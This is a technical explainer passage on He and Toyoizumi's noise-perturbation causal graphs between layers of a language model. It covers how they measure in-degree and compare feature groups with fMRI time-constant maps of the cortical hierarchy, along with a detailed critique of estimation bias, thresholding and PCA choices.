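# Causal graphs between neural network layers and their comparison with brain activity

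## Network layers, brain recordings and the idea that connects them

A causal graph between two layers of an artificial neural network shows which features of the lower layer influence which features of the higher one. The features are its nodes, and an edge runs from a lower-layer feature to a higher-layer feature when disturbing the first changes the second by more than some threshold. *Causal Graph in Language Model Rediscovers Cortical Hierarchy in Human Narrative Processing* (He and Toyoizumi, 2023) uses such a graph to compare a language model with the brain activity of people listening to stories.

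He and Toyoizumi started from an earlier finding that a language model's internal activity predicts the brain activity of people who hear the same words, even though nobody trained the model on brain data. The model and the brain may process language in similar ways, or the match may be superficial, because both respond to the same text. The researchers reasoned that a real similarity should extend to how each system combines information, and that they could test this with a causal graph.

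### Layers, tokens and the residual stream

A language model predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers then revises these lists, and the numbers after a given layer are called that layer's activations. OPT-125m, the main model He and Toyoizumi used, is a small public model with 12 layers and 768 numbers per token. A 1,000-token passage therefore produces a table with 1,000 rows and 768 columns at each layer.

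OPT-125m is a transformer, as are most current language models. Each layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each token's list on its own. Neither part overwrites the list. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there, and researchers who study the inner workings of networks call this running total the residual stream. For one token, leaving out a rescaling step, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

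$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell .$$

Applying the formula repeatedly shows that the stream at any layer equals the input embedding (the token's first list of numbers) plus everything that attention and the MLPs have added so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this research, describes the stream this way.

This is how information moves to later layers. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a simple case in which an attention head (one of several attention units in a layer) writes its output into the stream at layer one, and a head at layer two reads it. For example, the first head might add to the word "bank" the information that "river" came just before, and the second could use this to determine which meaning of "bank" applies. Information can also reach later layers unchanged. Because layers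 only add to the stream, part of what layer 4 holds is still there at layer 9, so a measured influence between the two layers mixes information that was simply carried forward with information that was combined along the way.

Each layer computes its activations from the layer below, and higher layers don't feed back into lower ones while the model processes a text. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes how attention uses only the current and earlier token positions, while the MLP uses only the current one. Attention excludes later tokens because the model is trained to predict the next token, and access to later ones would reveal the answer.

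So noise at the tenth token of layer 4 can change layer 9 only at the tenth token or later, and noise in layer 9 cannot change layer 4. The direction of every possible edge in a transformer is therefore known before any measurement, and only its strength is unknown. In brain research, by contrast, a correlation between two regions usually doesn't show which one drives the other.

### Features and principal components

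Below, a feature is one direction in a layer's activations that an analyst treats as a unit. The simplest kind is a raw dimension, one of the 768 columns in the table above. He and Toyoizumi mostly use principal components instead, which come from principal component analysis (PCA).

Each token's activations form a point in a space with 768 dimensions. PCA finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. This gives a rotated set of axes on which the activations are uncorrelated, ordered by how much the activations vary along each axis. Keeping only the first 20 axes replaces the activation table $X$ with a much narrower one, $\bar{X} = XM$, where $M$ is a 768 × 20 matrix. He and Toyoizumi chose 20 to balance accuracy and computing speed, following earlier work on brain prediction.

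PCA is convenient, but it ranks directions by variance, which is not the same as importance. One principal component can blend several unrelated properties of the text, and a property that is important to the model's computation but varies little may fall outside the first 20 components.

### Recording a brain and predicting it

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures brain activity indirectly. Active neurons draw oxygen-rich blood, which changes the magnetic signal that the scanner picks up. The scanner divides the brain into small boxes called voxels and produces one number per voxel per image. In *Topographic Mapping of a Hierarchy of Temporal Receptive Windows*, a 2011 story-listening study by Lerner, Honey and colleagues, a voxel measured 3 millimetres on each side and the scanner took a new image every 1.5 seconds. That interval is called the repetition time, or TR. He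 and Toyoizumi used a different and much larger set of recordings with the same TR.

The blood response lags behind the sound and spreads out over time. Lerner and colleagues allowed for a delay of about 5 seconds, and for one analysis they dropped every sentence shorter than 6 seconds because the spread made responses to such short stretches hard to separate. The words in their story lasted 0.7 seconds on average, so each image covered roughly two words, whereas a language model produces a list of numbers for every token. He and Toyoizumi therefore averaged the activations of all tokens that fell within the same TR, and they allowed for the delay when fitting the brain signal.

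An encoding model is a regression that predicts brain activity from features of a stimulus. Jain, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Language Modeling and the Promise of In Silico Experimentation*, write the brain's response as $R = f(S)$, where $S$ is the stimulus and $f$ is the unknown function that the voxel computes. The encoding model approximates $f$ with $g(L(S))$, where $L$ turns the stimulus into features and $g$ is a weighted sum of them. The researcher fits the weights on one part of the recording, predicts the rest, and reports prediction accuracy, which is the correlation between predicted and measured activity on the held-out part. Testing on held-out data matters because a regression with enough features can fit noise.

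The most important choice is what to use as $L$. It can be as simple as a column that holds 1 when a word describes an action and 0 otherwise. It can also be a static word vector, which gives "bank" the same numbers in every sentence, or the activations of a language model's layer, which depend on the words that came before. Jain and colleagues report that these activations easily outperform static vectors.

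Their comparison also partly explains why middle to late layers often predict the brain best, a pattern that He and Toyoizumi treat as well established. Little information has passed between tokens in the lowest layers, so activations there remain close to static word vectors, while activations in higher layers reflect more context. It is less clear why accuracy stops rising before the top. One plausible guess is that the last layers use much of the stream to choose the next token, which matters less for predicting the brain. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that these models predict brain responses extremely well and that the field is unsure why.

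The same middle to late layers tend to fit best both in brain regions that handle simple input and in those that handle complex meaning, although the two kinds of region carry different information. Picking the best layer for each region therefore does little to tell the regions apart. If the model has an ordering like the brain's, it may lie among the features *within* a layer, so He and Toyoizumi looked there.

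### The cortical hierarchy

The cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain. Neuroscientists order its areas from sensory regions, which receive input from the eyes, ears and skin, to regions that combine information from many sources or over long periods. In vision, neurons in areas higher in this order respond to larger patches of the visual field, because each takes input from many neurons in lower areas that cover smaller patches.

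Lerner and colleagues asked whether the auditory and language areas show the same pattern in time. They defined a region's temporal receptive window as the length of time before a response during which incoming information can affect that response. To map these windows, they cut a recording of a 7-minute story told live on stage into 608 words, 69 sentences (7.7 seconds on average) or 11 paragraphs (38 seconds), and shuffled the pieces at each scale. They played listeners the three scrambled versions, the intact story and the story backwards, and had data from 11 people for each version.

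Lerner and colleagues measured the reliability of each voxel's response by correlating each listener's signal with the average signal of the others. A region that responds only to the current sound should behave similarly across listeners whatever the order of the pieces, while a region that depends on context should lose its shared response once the shuffling destroys that context.

Early auditory cortex responded reliably to every version, including the story played backward. Farther along the upper temporal lobe, regions responded reliably only when words were intact, and farther still, only when sentences were. The junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, the precuneus (on the inner surface of the parietal lobe) and parts of frontal cortex responded reliably only when whole paragraphs were intact, and medial prefrontal cortex only to the complete story. During the scrambled versions,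 the signals in these regions fluctuated as strongly as during the intact story, but no longer in the same way across listeners.

*A hierarchy of temporal receptive windows in human cortex* (Hasson, Yang and colleagues, 2008) had already found the same pattern with silent films. Early visual areas responded reliably whether the films were played forwards, backwards or in scrambled pieces. A region high in this hierarchy does not necessarily specialise in language. *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network* points out that the areas that respond reliably only to intact paragraphs resemble the default mode network, a set of regions outside the core language system.

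A second line of evidence needs no story at all. Murray, Bernacchia and colleagues (2014), in *A hierarchy of intrinsic timescales across primate cortex*, studied the firing of single neurons in seven areas of the macaque cortex during the short wait before each trial of a task. They measured how well a neuron's firing at one moment predicts its firing a little later, and how fast this correlation fades as the gap $\Delta$ grows. The fading followed an exponential curve,

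$$R(\Delta) = A\,[\,e^{-\Delta/\tau} + B\,],$$

where $A$ sets the height, $B$ stands for much slower fluctuations, and $\tau$ is the time constant, which Murray and colleagues call the intrinsic timescale. It ranged from about 50 to 350 milliseconds, shortest in sensory areas and longest in prefrontal ones, and the order largely matched the one that anatomists had drawn from the wiring between areas.

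A temporal receptive window describes how far back in time the stimulus still affects neural activity, while a time constant describes how slowly the activity itself changes. The two tend to rise together across the cortex, which is why He and Toyoizumi could use time constants to measure the hierarchy. They had to compute the constants from fMRI, where the slow blood response stretches milliseconds into seconds. *Intrinsic timescales as an organizational principle of neural processing* (Manea, Zilverstand and colleagues, 2022) gives some support for this step, because fMRI in nine macaques largely reproduced the orderings that other groups had found from neurons. Those recordings captured spontaneous activity, however, and during a story, slow changes in the story itself can also lengthen a voxel's time constant.

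### From the workspace to a hypothesis

He and Toyoizumi used a theory of consciousness to connect the hierarchy with a graph. *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2001) proposes that many specialised circuits work in parallel and unconsciously, each on its own kind of input. Another system, the global workspace, consists of neurons whose long-distance connections can link these circuits. Information becomes conscious when attention amplifies it and holds it in the workspace long enough for other circuits, such as those for memory, evaluation and action, to use it. Workspace neurons seem especially dense in prefrontal and anterior cingulate cortex, though the workspace has no fixed borders in the theory.

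He and Toyoizumi infer from this that higher cortical areas integrate information from more source areas. They reason that if a language model processes information as the brain does, features in its middle to late layers that draw on many lower-layer features should better predict higher cortical areas, and those that draw on few should better predict lower ones. They measure the number of sources by a feature's in-degree, which is the number of links in the graph that enter it from the lower layer.

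The hypothesis follows only loosely from the theory. Dehaene and Naccache do not rank cortical areas by how many inputs they have. Their subject is access, and the workspace's outputs matter at least as much as its inputs. Dehaene's lecture slides at the Collège de France (2026) describe the workspace as a limited-capacity system that broadcasts to all other processors. The theory also relies on top-down amplification, and a transformer reading a text has no path from higher layers back to lower ones. A positive result would therefore provide very little evidence about consciousness in language models. The receptive-field account behind the work of Lerner and colleagues, in which higher areas pool the output of many lower ones, leads to the same prediction with fewer assumptions.

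He and Toyoizumi's test of the hypothesis runs in five steps.

1. Feed the transcript of a story to the model, record the activations of a lower and a higher layer (layers 4 and 9 in the main analysis), and reduce each to 20 principal components.
2. Add random noise to the lower layer and measure how each higher-layer component responds. This gives the influence matrix, a table with lower-layer components as rows and higher-layer components as columns.
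3. Keep the entries above the median as links, and count the links that enter each higher-layer component.
4. Split the higher-layer components into a high in-degree half and a low in-degree half, and fit a separate encoding model to the brain recordings with each half.
5. Subtract the low group's prediction accuracy from the high group's at every point of the cortex, and compare this difference map with the map of time constants.

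## Measuring influence by adding noise to a layer

The influence matrix comes from an experiment on the language model. He and Toyoizumi run the story transcript through OPT-125m twice, adding random numbers to the activations of layer 4 the second time, and compare the two runs at layer 9. A trained model produces the same activations whenever it processes the same text, so any difference at layer 9 comes from the added noise.

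The noise, $dX$, and the resulting change in the higher layer, $dY$, each have 768 numbers per token. He and Toyoizumi project both onto 20 principal components, giving $d\bar{X}$ and $d\bar{Y}$. They then take one component from each layer, multiply the change in the higher layer's component at each token by the noise in the lower layer's component $\tau$ tokens earlier, and average the products over the text. In the phrase "river bank", a lag of $\tau = 1$ pairs the noise at "river" with the change at "bank".

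If raising the lower-layer component tends to raise the higher-layer one $\tau$ tokens later, the average is positive, and if it tends to lower it, the average is negative. Without any effect, positive and negative products balance and the average tends towards zero. He and Toyoizumi take the absolute value of the average at each lag and add up the lags, which leaves one number for each pair of components:

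$$C_{ij} = \sum_{\tau \ge 0} \left| \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t} d\bar{X}_{i,\,t-\tau}\; d\bar{Y}_{j,\,t} \right| .$$

$T$ is the number of tokens. The preprint uses two opposite conventions for the order of the indices. Its formula puts the higher-layer component first, while the caption of its matrix figure assigns row $i$ to layer 4 and column $j$ to layer 9. The equation above follows the figure, with sources as rows and targets as columns, so each column contains all the incoming influences on one higher-layer component.

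### What the average estimates

Assume that the noise values are independent of one another, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Rotating such noise onto principal components preserves these properties. If the noise is small, the network responds almost linearly, and the change in component $j$ at token $t$ is a sum over everything that the noise disturbed at that token and earlier ones:

$$d\bar{Y}_{j,t} \approx \sum_{s \le t} \sum_{k} J_{kj}(s,t)\, dX_{k,s} .$$

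Here $J_{kj}(s,t)$ is the entry of the Jacobian that gives the rate at which component $j$ at token $t$ changes with direction $k$ at token $s$. The index $k$ runs over all 768 directions of layer 4, including the 748 that PCA discards as well as the 20 components it keeps.

Now multiply both sides by the noise in component $i$ at token $t-\tau$ and average over many draws of the noise. Two different noise values are independent, so their product averages to zero and nearly every term disappears. In the one remaining term the noise value multiplies itself, and its square averages to $\sigma^2$:

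$$\mathbb{E}\left[ d\bar{X}_{i,\,t-\tau}\; d\bar{Y}_{j,\,t} \right] \approx \sigma^2 J_{ij}(t-\tau,\, t) .$$

Averaging over tokens gives $\sigma^2$ times the mean Jacobian $\bar{J}_{ij}(\tau)$ at lag $\tau$. An entry of the influence matrix is therefore about $\sigma^2 \sum_\tau |\bar{J}_{ij}(\tau)|$, plus sampling error. The factor $\sigma^2$ is the same for every entry, so it doesn't change their order, but readers need its value to interpret the size of an entry.

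For Gaussian noise there is an exact version. Stein's lemma, which *Time-Reversible Bridges of Data with Machine Learning* (2024) gives in the form that applies here, relates the average product to the average derivative for any function $g$ that is reasonably smooth:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[ g(x+\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon \right] = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[ g'(x+\varepsilon) \right] .$$

The derivative on the right is averaged over the disturbed activations around $x$. As *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) points out, the noise method therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the derivative of a smoothed version of the function, which makes it biased for the original function. This bias can be large when the noise reaches many dimensions, and He and Toyoizumi disturb 768 at each token. *The Cost of Mismatch* (2026), which analyses the same estimator for reinforcement learning,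 gives a bound on the bias that grows in proportion to the noise size and to the square root of the number of disturbed dimensions.

Engineers have used this approach for decades to study systems whose internal workings they don't know. Lee and Schetzen (1965), in *Measurement of the Wiener Kernels of a Non-linear System by Cross-correlation*, showed how to correlate a system's output with its past inputs to recover how the output depends on them. Marmarelis (1976) worked out the estimation errors for test signals that only approximate ideal noise. The standard method assumes that a system responds the same way at all times, but a transformer's attention weights change with every token, so the noise estimator can only return an average over these changing responses.

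*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, introduced a more recent related method called the Jacobian lens. The lens averages the Jacobian from a middle layer to the final layer over token positions and 1,000 prompts, and the researchers use this average to find which words an activation disposes the model to produce. They compute the derivatives by backpropagation, as in training, so they need no noise. Because He and Toyoizumi's matrix is also an averaged Jacobian, much of the mathematical work on the lens applies to it too.

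### Effects that cancel

Suppose a lower-layer component raises a higher-layer one at a rate of 0.5 on half the tokens and lowers it at a rate of 0.5 on the other half. The influence is equally strong at every token, but its average is zero. Taking the absolute value after averaging doesn't help, because the positive and negative effects have already cancelled.

This could easily happen in language. A component that responds to praise might increase the activity of a higher-layer component in plain sentences and decrease it in negated ones. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, give the example of a text that announces "today is opposite day", after which the model has to process each feature differently. They measure the problem with context coherence, which is the size of the average response divided by the average size of the response. It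 equals 1 when a disturbance has the same effect in every context and 0 when the effects cancel completely. They also warn that an averaged Jacobian may not resemble any of the individual Jacobians.

Cancellation is an especially serious problem for He and Toyoizumi because they want to measure how much information a feature integrates. A higher-layer feature might multiply two lower-layer components, $y = x_1 x_2$. It fully combines its inputs, since neither determines the output without the other. The derivative of $y$ with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which averages zero over the text used to compute the principal components. By the same reasoning, the mean influence of each input on $y$ is zero. A feature that adds the two components would instead get two strong entries in the matrix. In-degree computed from the matrix thus counts inputs that a feature treats roughly the same way throughout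 the text, and it can miss inputs whose effect depends on context.

Anthropic's researchers average Jacobians across prompts because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes a model's general tendency to express a concept with how it uses the concept in that prompt, and they want only the general tendency. It is less clear why a measure of integration should discard the prompt-specific use.

Analysts can avoid the cancellation by squaring each rate of response before averaging. *JLD* (2026), which uses Jacobians to measure how different two images look, squares for this reason. In the example above, every squared rate is 0.25, so the average is 0.25 and its square root is 0.5, the true strength. Squaring works best with exact derivatives, because a single draw of noise gives a very poor estimate of the derivative at any one token.

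He and Toyoizumi's sum over lags prevents one kind of cancellation. If a component raises another component at the next token and lowers it five tokens later, each lag adds a positive amount to the sum. The Jacobian lens averages over lags first, so the two effects would offset each other.

### Sampling error

A finite text also leaves some chance correlation where there is no influence at all. The preprint doesn't give the size of its noise, so take some made-up numbers. The noise in each lower-layer component has a standard deviation of 1, the change in one higher-layer component has a standard deviation of 3, and the text has 10,000 tokens. If the two are unrelated, their product has a standard deviation of 3, and the average of 10,000 products has a standard error of

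$$\frac{1 \times 3}{\sqrt{10{,}000}} = 0.03 .$$

An error with a standard deviation of 0.03 is small for a single lag, but He and Toyoizumi sum absolute values over the lags, so positive and negative errors don't cancel. The absolute value of a normally distributed error averages about 0.8 times its standard deviation, or 0.024 here. With 20 lags, a matrix entry would be about 0.48 even if there were no true influence.

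This floor also varies by chance between entries, with a standard deviation of about 0.08. A real effect of 0.1 at one lag would be easy to detect at that lag, because it would be more than three standard errors from zero, but it would raise the sum over 20 lags by only about 0.08. An entry with a real effect would therefore be hard to distinguish from neighbouring entries without one.

The floor is also higher for some components than for others. *A Formal Kinetic Theory for Zeroth-Order Newton Dynamics* (2026) derives the error of a closely related noise-based estimate. With unit noise, one sample's estimate of the derivative $g_i$ has variance $\|g\|^2 + g_i^2$, where $\|g\|^2$ is the sum of all the squared derivatives. Most of the error therefore comes from how strongly the target responds to noise overall, including noise at other tokens and in the 748 directions that the matrix leaves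 out. In the example, a higher-layer component whose response has a standard deviation of 6 would have a floor of 0.96 in every row of its column, twice that of the first component. He and Toyoizumi keep the entries above the median as links, so such a component could get many links simply because its response varies a lot.

To measure the floor alone, an analyst can replace $d\bar{X}$ in the formula with fresh random numbers that never entered the model and compute the matrix again. Subtracting the result column by column removes most of the bias. Longer texts and repeated noise draws also help, but slowly, since halving the error takes four times as many samples.

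Exact derivatives would remove the sampling noise from the random disturbances. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) averages 1,000 exact Jacobians for each layer, but it feeds in one token at a time and so leaves out influence between tokens. Including that influence requires much more computation. One backward pass from one component at one token gives its derivatives with respect to all earlier tokens, so 20 components and 10,000 tokens require 200,000 passes. The main advantage of the noise method is that it needs only a normal run and a disturbed run over the text.

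### Why the estimate is causal

He and Toyoizumi draw the noise at random, so it has no systematic relation to the story or to anything else in the model. If the noise added to a layer 4 component predicts a change at layer 9, it must have caused that change.

Correlating the ordinary activations of the two layers wouldn't support the same conclusion. A layer 4 component and a layer 9 component might both rise whenever a character speaks, even if the second draws its information from some other direction of layer 4. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give a condition under which ordinary activations would be enough. If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear fit from the lower layer to the higher one:

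$$\mathbb{E}[J] = \mathrm{Cov}(Y, X)\, \mathrm{Cov}(X)^{-1} .$$

This formula puts the outputs in the rows, as is usual for Jacobians. Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from Gaussian, because a few are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Adding noise doesn't require Gaussian activations, because the experimenter chooses the noise distribution.

The word "causal" applies only to the model, though. Nobody disturbs the listeners' brains, so the later comparison with fMRI rests on correlation.

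Even inside the model, the experiment measures the effect of an artificial disturbance. If each of the 768 values receives independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the total disturbance has a length of about $28\sigma$. This noise is equally large in every direction, whereas activations during normal reading vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Noise that is tiny compared with the largest activations can therefore be huge compared with the normal variation in some directions, and it may put the model in a state that no text would produce. The later layers' response to such a state may be poor evidence of how they process a story.

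Smaller noise reduces the problem with almost no loss of precision. As long as the response stays linear, the signal and the sampling error shrink together until numerical rounding interferes. He and Toyoizumi could have shown that their noise was small enough by halving it and checking that the matrix kept the same pattern.

### Copying through the residual stream

Part of the influence the experiment finds is copying, because the residual stream carries noise added at layer 4 forward to layer 9. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* writes the Jacobian of one block as $I + \partial f/\partial h$, where $f$ is the block's update and the identity matrix $I$ represents copying. The product of these Jacobians over the five blocks from layer 4 to layer 9 expands into a sum that includes $I$, though later updates may offset part of the copied noise.

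In raw dimensions, the copying term is easy to recognise because it adds 1 to each diagonal entry and nothing elsewhere. In principal components, the term stays on the diagonal if both layers use the same PCA. If each layer has its own PCA, the copied amount from component $i$ to component $j$ is the cosine of the angle between their axes, so copying is spread over many entries. A higher-layer component whose axis lies at a moderate angle to several lower-layer axes may then seem to integrate several sources when it only contains the same information in rotated coordinates.

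One way to separate copying from computation is by lag. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) explains that, in a single attention layer, the identity term appears only where the source and target tokens are the same, while influence between different tokens must pass through attention heads. A matrix that summed only lags of one token or more would therefore contain no direct copying. It would also omit processing within a token, so reporting lag zero separately would be better than dropping it.

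### Questions about the procedure

Samuel Nastase, first author of the paper that released the brain recordings He and Toyoizumi used, comments on the method in *Open review of He & Toyoizumi* (2024). He describes the causal analysis as novel and intuitive, but says he doesn't feel he understands how it works from the description. Nastase knew of no precedent for it in the field and asked whether research on language models had used anything similar. The older engineering work and the later Jacobian lens partly address his concerns by establishing what this kind of average estimates, but they don't show that counting the large entries measures integration.

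His questions about PCA include whether the causal analysis uses the same reduced features as the brain prediction, whether He and Toyoizumi fitted one PCA or two, and whether an influence between principal components means the same thing as an influence between the original dimensions. The number of PCAs matters because of copying. The last question is harder, because PCA finds the directions that vary most in this set of stories. Other stories would give other axes, and the influence matrix would change even though the model had not. Ostrow and colleagues also prove that a direction with a large average effect on later layers may account for almost none of the variance in the activations, so the 20 components can miss it.

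Nastase also asks whether the delays $\tau$ are measured in tokens. The derivation makes sense only if they are, because the noise differs from token to token. The difference between tokens and brain images is large: He and Toyoizumi equate 50 tokens with about 10 images, so 20 tokens are about 6 seconds of speech, while 20 images are 30 seconds.

The preprint doesn't state the range of $\tau$, and both short and long ranges have drawbacks. A long range adds noise from lags with little real influence. With the made-up numbers above, the floor rises from 0.12 with five lags to 1.2 with fifty. A short range leaves out long-distance effects. Yan and colleagues measured how strongly a disturbance at each token affects the final layer at each later token, and found that a small share of the token pairs accounts for most of the effect. Many of these pairs join a token to itself or to a near neighbour,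 which a short range would cover. Others involve a few special positions that influence tokens throughout the text, and averaging by lag understates their influence whatever the range. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the first and 501st tokens form one of 500 pairs at a lag of 500, so averaging dilutes the first token's influence on the 501st to almost nothing.

Finally, Nastase calls the choice of layers "fairly arbitrary". He and Toyoizumi picked layer 9 because it predicts brain activity best, but they don't explain why they paired it with layer 4. Each layer inherits context from all the layers below it, so a component with few sources in layer 4 might have many in layer 6. One reason to prefer a moderate distance is that copying makes up most of the Jacobian between neighbouring layers. Another is that a linear description becomes less accurate over long distances, as Yan and colleagues found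 in the open model Qwen3-8B when they moved the source layer away from the target. But these reasons don't favour layer 4 in particular. He and Toyoizumi repeated the analysis with layers 3 and 8 of the same model, layers 6 and 12 of the larger OPT-350m, and layers 4 and 9 of GPT-2, an older model from OpenAI. Nastase regards these as spot checks and suggests testing the combinations of layers systematically. A model with 12 layers has only 66 pairs.

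## Turning influence into a graph and feature groups

Sampling error leaves hardly any of the 400 entries in the influence matrix at exactly zero, so building a graph requires a rule for how large an entry must be to count as a link. He and Toyoizumi take the median of all 400 entries and keep every entry above it. The in-degree of layer 9 component $j$ is the number of entries they keep in its column,

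$$k^{\text{in}}_j = \sum_{i=1}^{20} \mathbf{1}\left[ C_{ij} > m \right],$$

where $m$ is the median and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Counting along row $i$ instead gives the out-degree of layer 4 component $i$.

### Half of all entries become links

Apart from ties, half the entries in any matrix lie above their median, so a 20 × 20 matrix always has 200 links, and its mean in-degree and mean out-degree are both 10. A trained model, an untrained model and a table of random numbers would all produce these values. Their graphs can differ only in how the links are distributed over columns and rows.

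The fixed total makes in-degree a relative measure. If the influences on one component grow and it gains a link, another component must lose one, even if the influences on that other component haven't changed. An in-degree of 12 means that a component has more large entries than the average component in the same matrix, not that 12 sources have a real effect on it.

Researchers who study brain networks also often keep a fixed share of links, a method called proportional thresholding. Many graph measures depend heavily on the number of links, so graphs of different density are hard to compare. The review *Introduction to correlation networks* (2023) warns that the share is arbitrary and that the method can include spurious links. Brain studies usually keep far fewer links than He and Toyoizumi. For example, *Functional Network Organization Underlying Individual Differences in False Feedback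 Susceptibility* uses shares from 10% to 25%, with 15% as its main setting, partly to limit spurious links.

Samuel Nastase asks in his *Open review of He & Toyoizumi* how and why they chose their threshold, and the preprint gives no reason. The median is practical because the size of the noise doesn't change the graph, as long as the response is linear. It also lets in-degrees vary more widely than a stricter threshold would. If only the top 5% of entries became links, 20 components would share 20 links, and many would tie at an in-degree of zero or one.

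Some variation in in-degree arises by chance. If 200 links fell at random on the 400 entries, the in-degrees would have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{20 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{380}{399}} \approx 2.2 .$$

Splitting these random in-degrees at the median would give a "high" half averaging nearly 12 links and a "low" half averaging just over 8. Finding two groups with different in-degrees is therefore not evidence of structure in the model.

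He and Toyoizumi also computed in-degrees for the model's raw dimensions, without PCA, and 98% of them lay between 300 and 500. If they applied the same median rule to all 768 dimensions, the mean in-degree was 384, and random links would have put 98% of the in-degrees between roughly 352 and 416. The actual spread is much wider, so something systematic affects which dimensions get many links. It could be the diversity of their sources, but it could also be the overall strength of the influences on them, or the noise floor, which is higher for features that respond strongly to noise.

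### From degrees to groups

Nastase also asks how the threshold relates to the high and low in-degree groups. The threshold for counting a matrix entry as a link is the median of all 400 entries, while the groups come from ranking the 20 components by in-degree and splitting the ranking in the middle. A stricter threshold would leave fewer links, but each group would still have 10 components.

Equal group sizes make the later comparison with the brain fairer, because a regression with more inputs can have an advantage. But the cut in the middle is crude, since it puts components with 11 and 20 incoming links in the same group and may separate components with 10 and 11. In-degrees are whole numbers that average 10, so several components could tie at the boundary, and the preprint doesn't explain how to break ties.

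He and Toyoizumi also used the same matrix to split layer 4's components into a high and a low out-degree half. They expected the high half to predict lower cortical areas better because early layers already predict those areas well. They compared the high out-degree half of layer 4 with both the high in-degree half of layer 9 and the low out-degree half of layer 4. Both difference maps correlated with the map of brain time constants.

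Under the workspace theory, a feature with many outgoing links should, if anything, resemble higher cortical areas, because the workspace broadcasts widely. The expected direction therefore doesn't follow from the theory. The comparison between layers also changes both the layer and the kind of degree, so only the comparison within layer 4 isolates out-degree.

### Strength and diversity

He and Toyoizumi's hypothesis concerns features that draw on "a more diverse range of source features". In-degree tests this hypothesis well only if components with more links really draw on more sources. A small example with invented numbers shows how this can fail. Three higher-layer components, A, B and C, receive influence from the same three lower-layer components.

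| Component | Influence from each source | Total influence | In-degree | In-degree after scaling | Effective number of sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 2.5 | 3 | 1 | 2.99 |
| B | 0.3, 0.2, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 2 | 2.92 |
| C | 0.6, 0, 0.1 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1.32 |

The median of the nine influences is 0.3. All three of A's inputs exceed it, none of B's do, and one of C's does. B therefore has no links and a lower in-degree than C, even though B's influence comes almost evenly from three sources and most of C's comes from one.

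Dividing each component's inputs by their total removes the differences in strength. A's inputs become 0.36, 0.32 and 0.32, B's become 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33, and C's become 0.86, 0 and 0.14. The median is now 0.32, and the in-degrees are 1, 2 and 1. B's weakness no longer lowers its in-degree, but A now looks no more diverse than C. A's shares are so similar that they all lie close to the median, and tiny differences determine which ones count as links. If A's three inputs were exactly equal, it would have no links.

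A better approach is to skip the threshold and measure how evenly the influence is spread. If $p_{ij}$ is source $i$'s share of the total influence on component $j$, the effective number of sources is

$$N_j = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_{ij}^2} .$$

It equals 1 if all the influence comes from one source, and 20 if 20 sources contribute equally. *Weighted Multiplex Networks* (2013) uses this quantity to measure a node's effective number of links. In the example, the quantity is 2.99 for A, 2.92 for B and 1.32 for C, which correctly places A and B close together and C far below them.

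A single threshold for the whole matrix thus mixes the strength of influence with the diversity of its sources. Serrano, Boguñá and Vespignani (2009), in *Extracting the multiscale backbone of complex weighted networks*, describe the same problem in networks such as the one linking 1,078 US airports, where a global threshold systematically excludes nodes whose connections are all weak. A route with few passengers can still be a small airport's main connection.

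The problem could easily affect He and Toyoizumi's groups. The first principal component of layer 9 varies more than the twentieth by construction. If the first also responds more strongly to noise, the entries in its column will tend to be larger, and the high in-degree group may largely consist of the leading principal components. Correlating in-degree with a component's place in the PCA order would be an easy check, but the preprint doesn't report this correlation.

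Even the effective number of sources depends on the choice of axes. For small noise and a single lag, the average response of a higher-layer component is a weighted sum of the noise in the lower-layer components, which corresponds to one direction in layer 4. The component would have one source if one of the 20 axes pointed in that direction, and 20 equal sources if the direction lay at the same angle to all 20 axes, although the model's computation would be the same. Counting sources is meaningful only if the axes are meaningful units, which PCA doesn't guarantee.

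### Keeping only significant effects

A significance test lets the number of links depend on the data. Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, use one to build graphs of image classifiers. To find the nodes a network needs to recognise the digit 3, they start from the output for 3 and work backwards. For each node in the last hidden layer, they remove or shrink its outgoing weights and measure how the score for 3 changes over many images. They then use a z-test with a threshold of 0.05 to check whether the average change differs from zero.

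If the score falls significantly, Ahmad and colleagues classify the node as necessary. If it rises, they treat the node as a distraction. The necessary nodes become the targets for the layer below. There, the researchers change only the weights that lead to these targets and measure the score for the digit 3 again. They repeat this for the earlier layers. In LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, they found 8 relevant nodes for the digit 3 in the second convolutional layer.

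To test how stable these graphs are, Ahmad and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times on larger image classifiers, multiplying the weights by random factors between about 0.01 and 0.5. They report that 98% to 100% of the nodes appeared in every run, so the choice of nodes hardly depends on how much they shrink the weights.

Part of this stability follows from arithmetic, however. In the last step of such a network, the score is a weighted sum of the hidden activations, so halving a node's outgoing weights changes the score by exactly half as much as removing them, for every image. The average change and its standard error both halve, and the z-value stays the same. The runs also varied only the intervention, so they don't show whether other images or a retrained network would give the same graph. A separate experiment provides better evidence. When Ahmad and colleagues masked fewer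 than 20% of the most critical nodes for a class, accuracy on that class dropped sharply.

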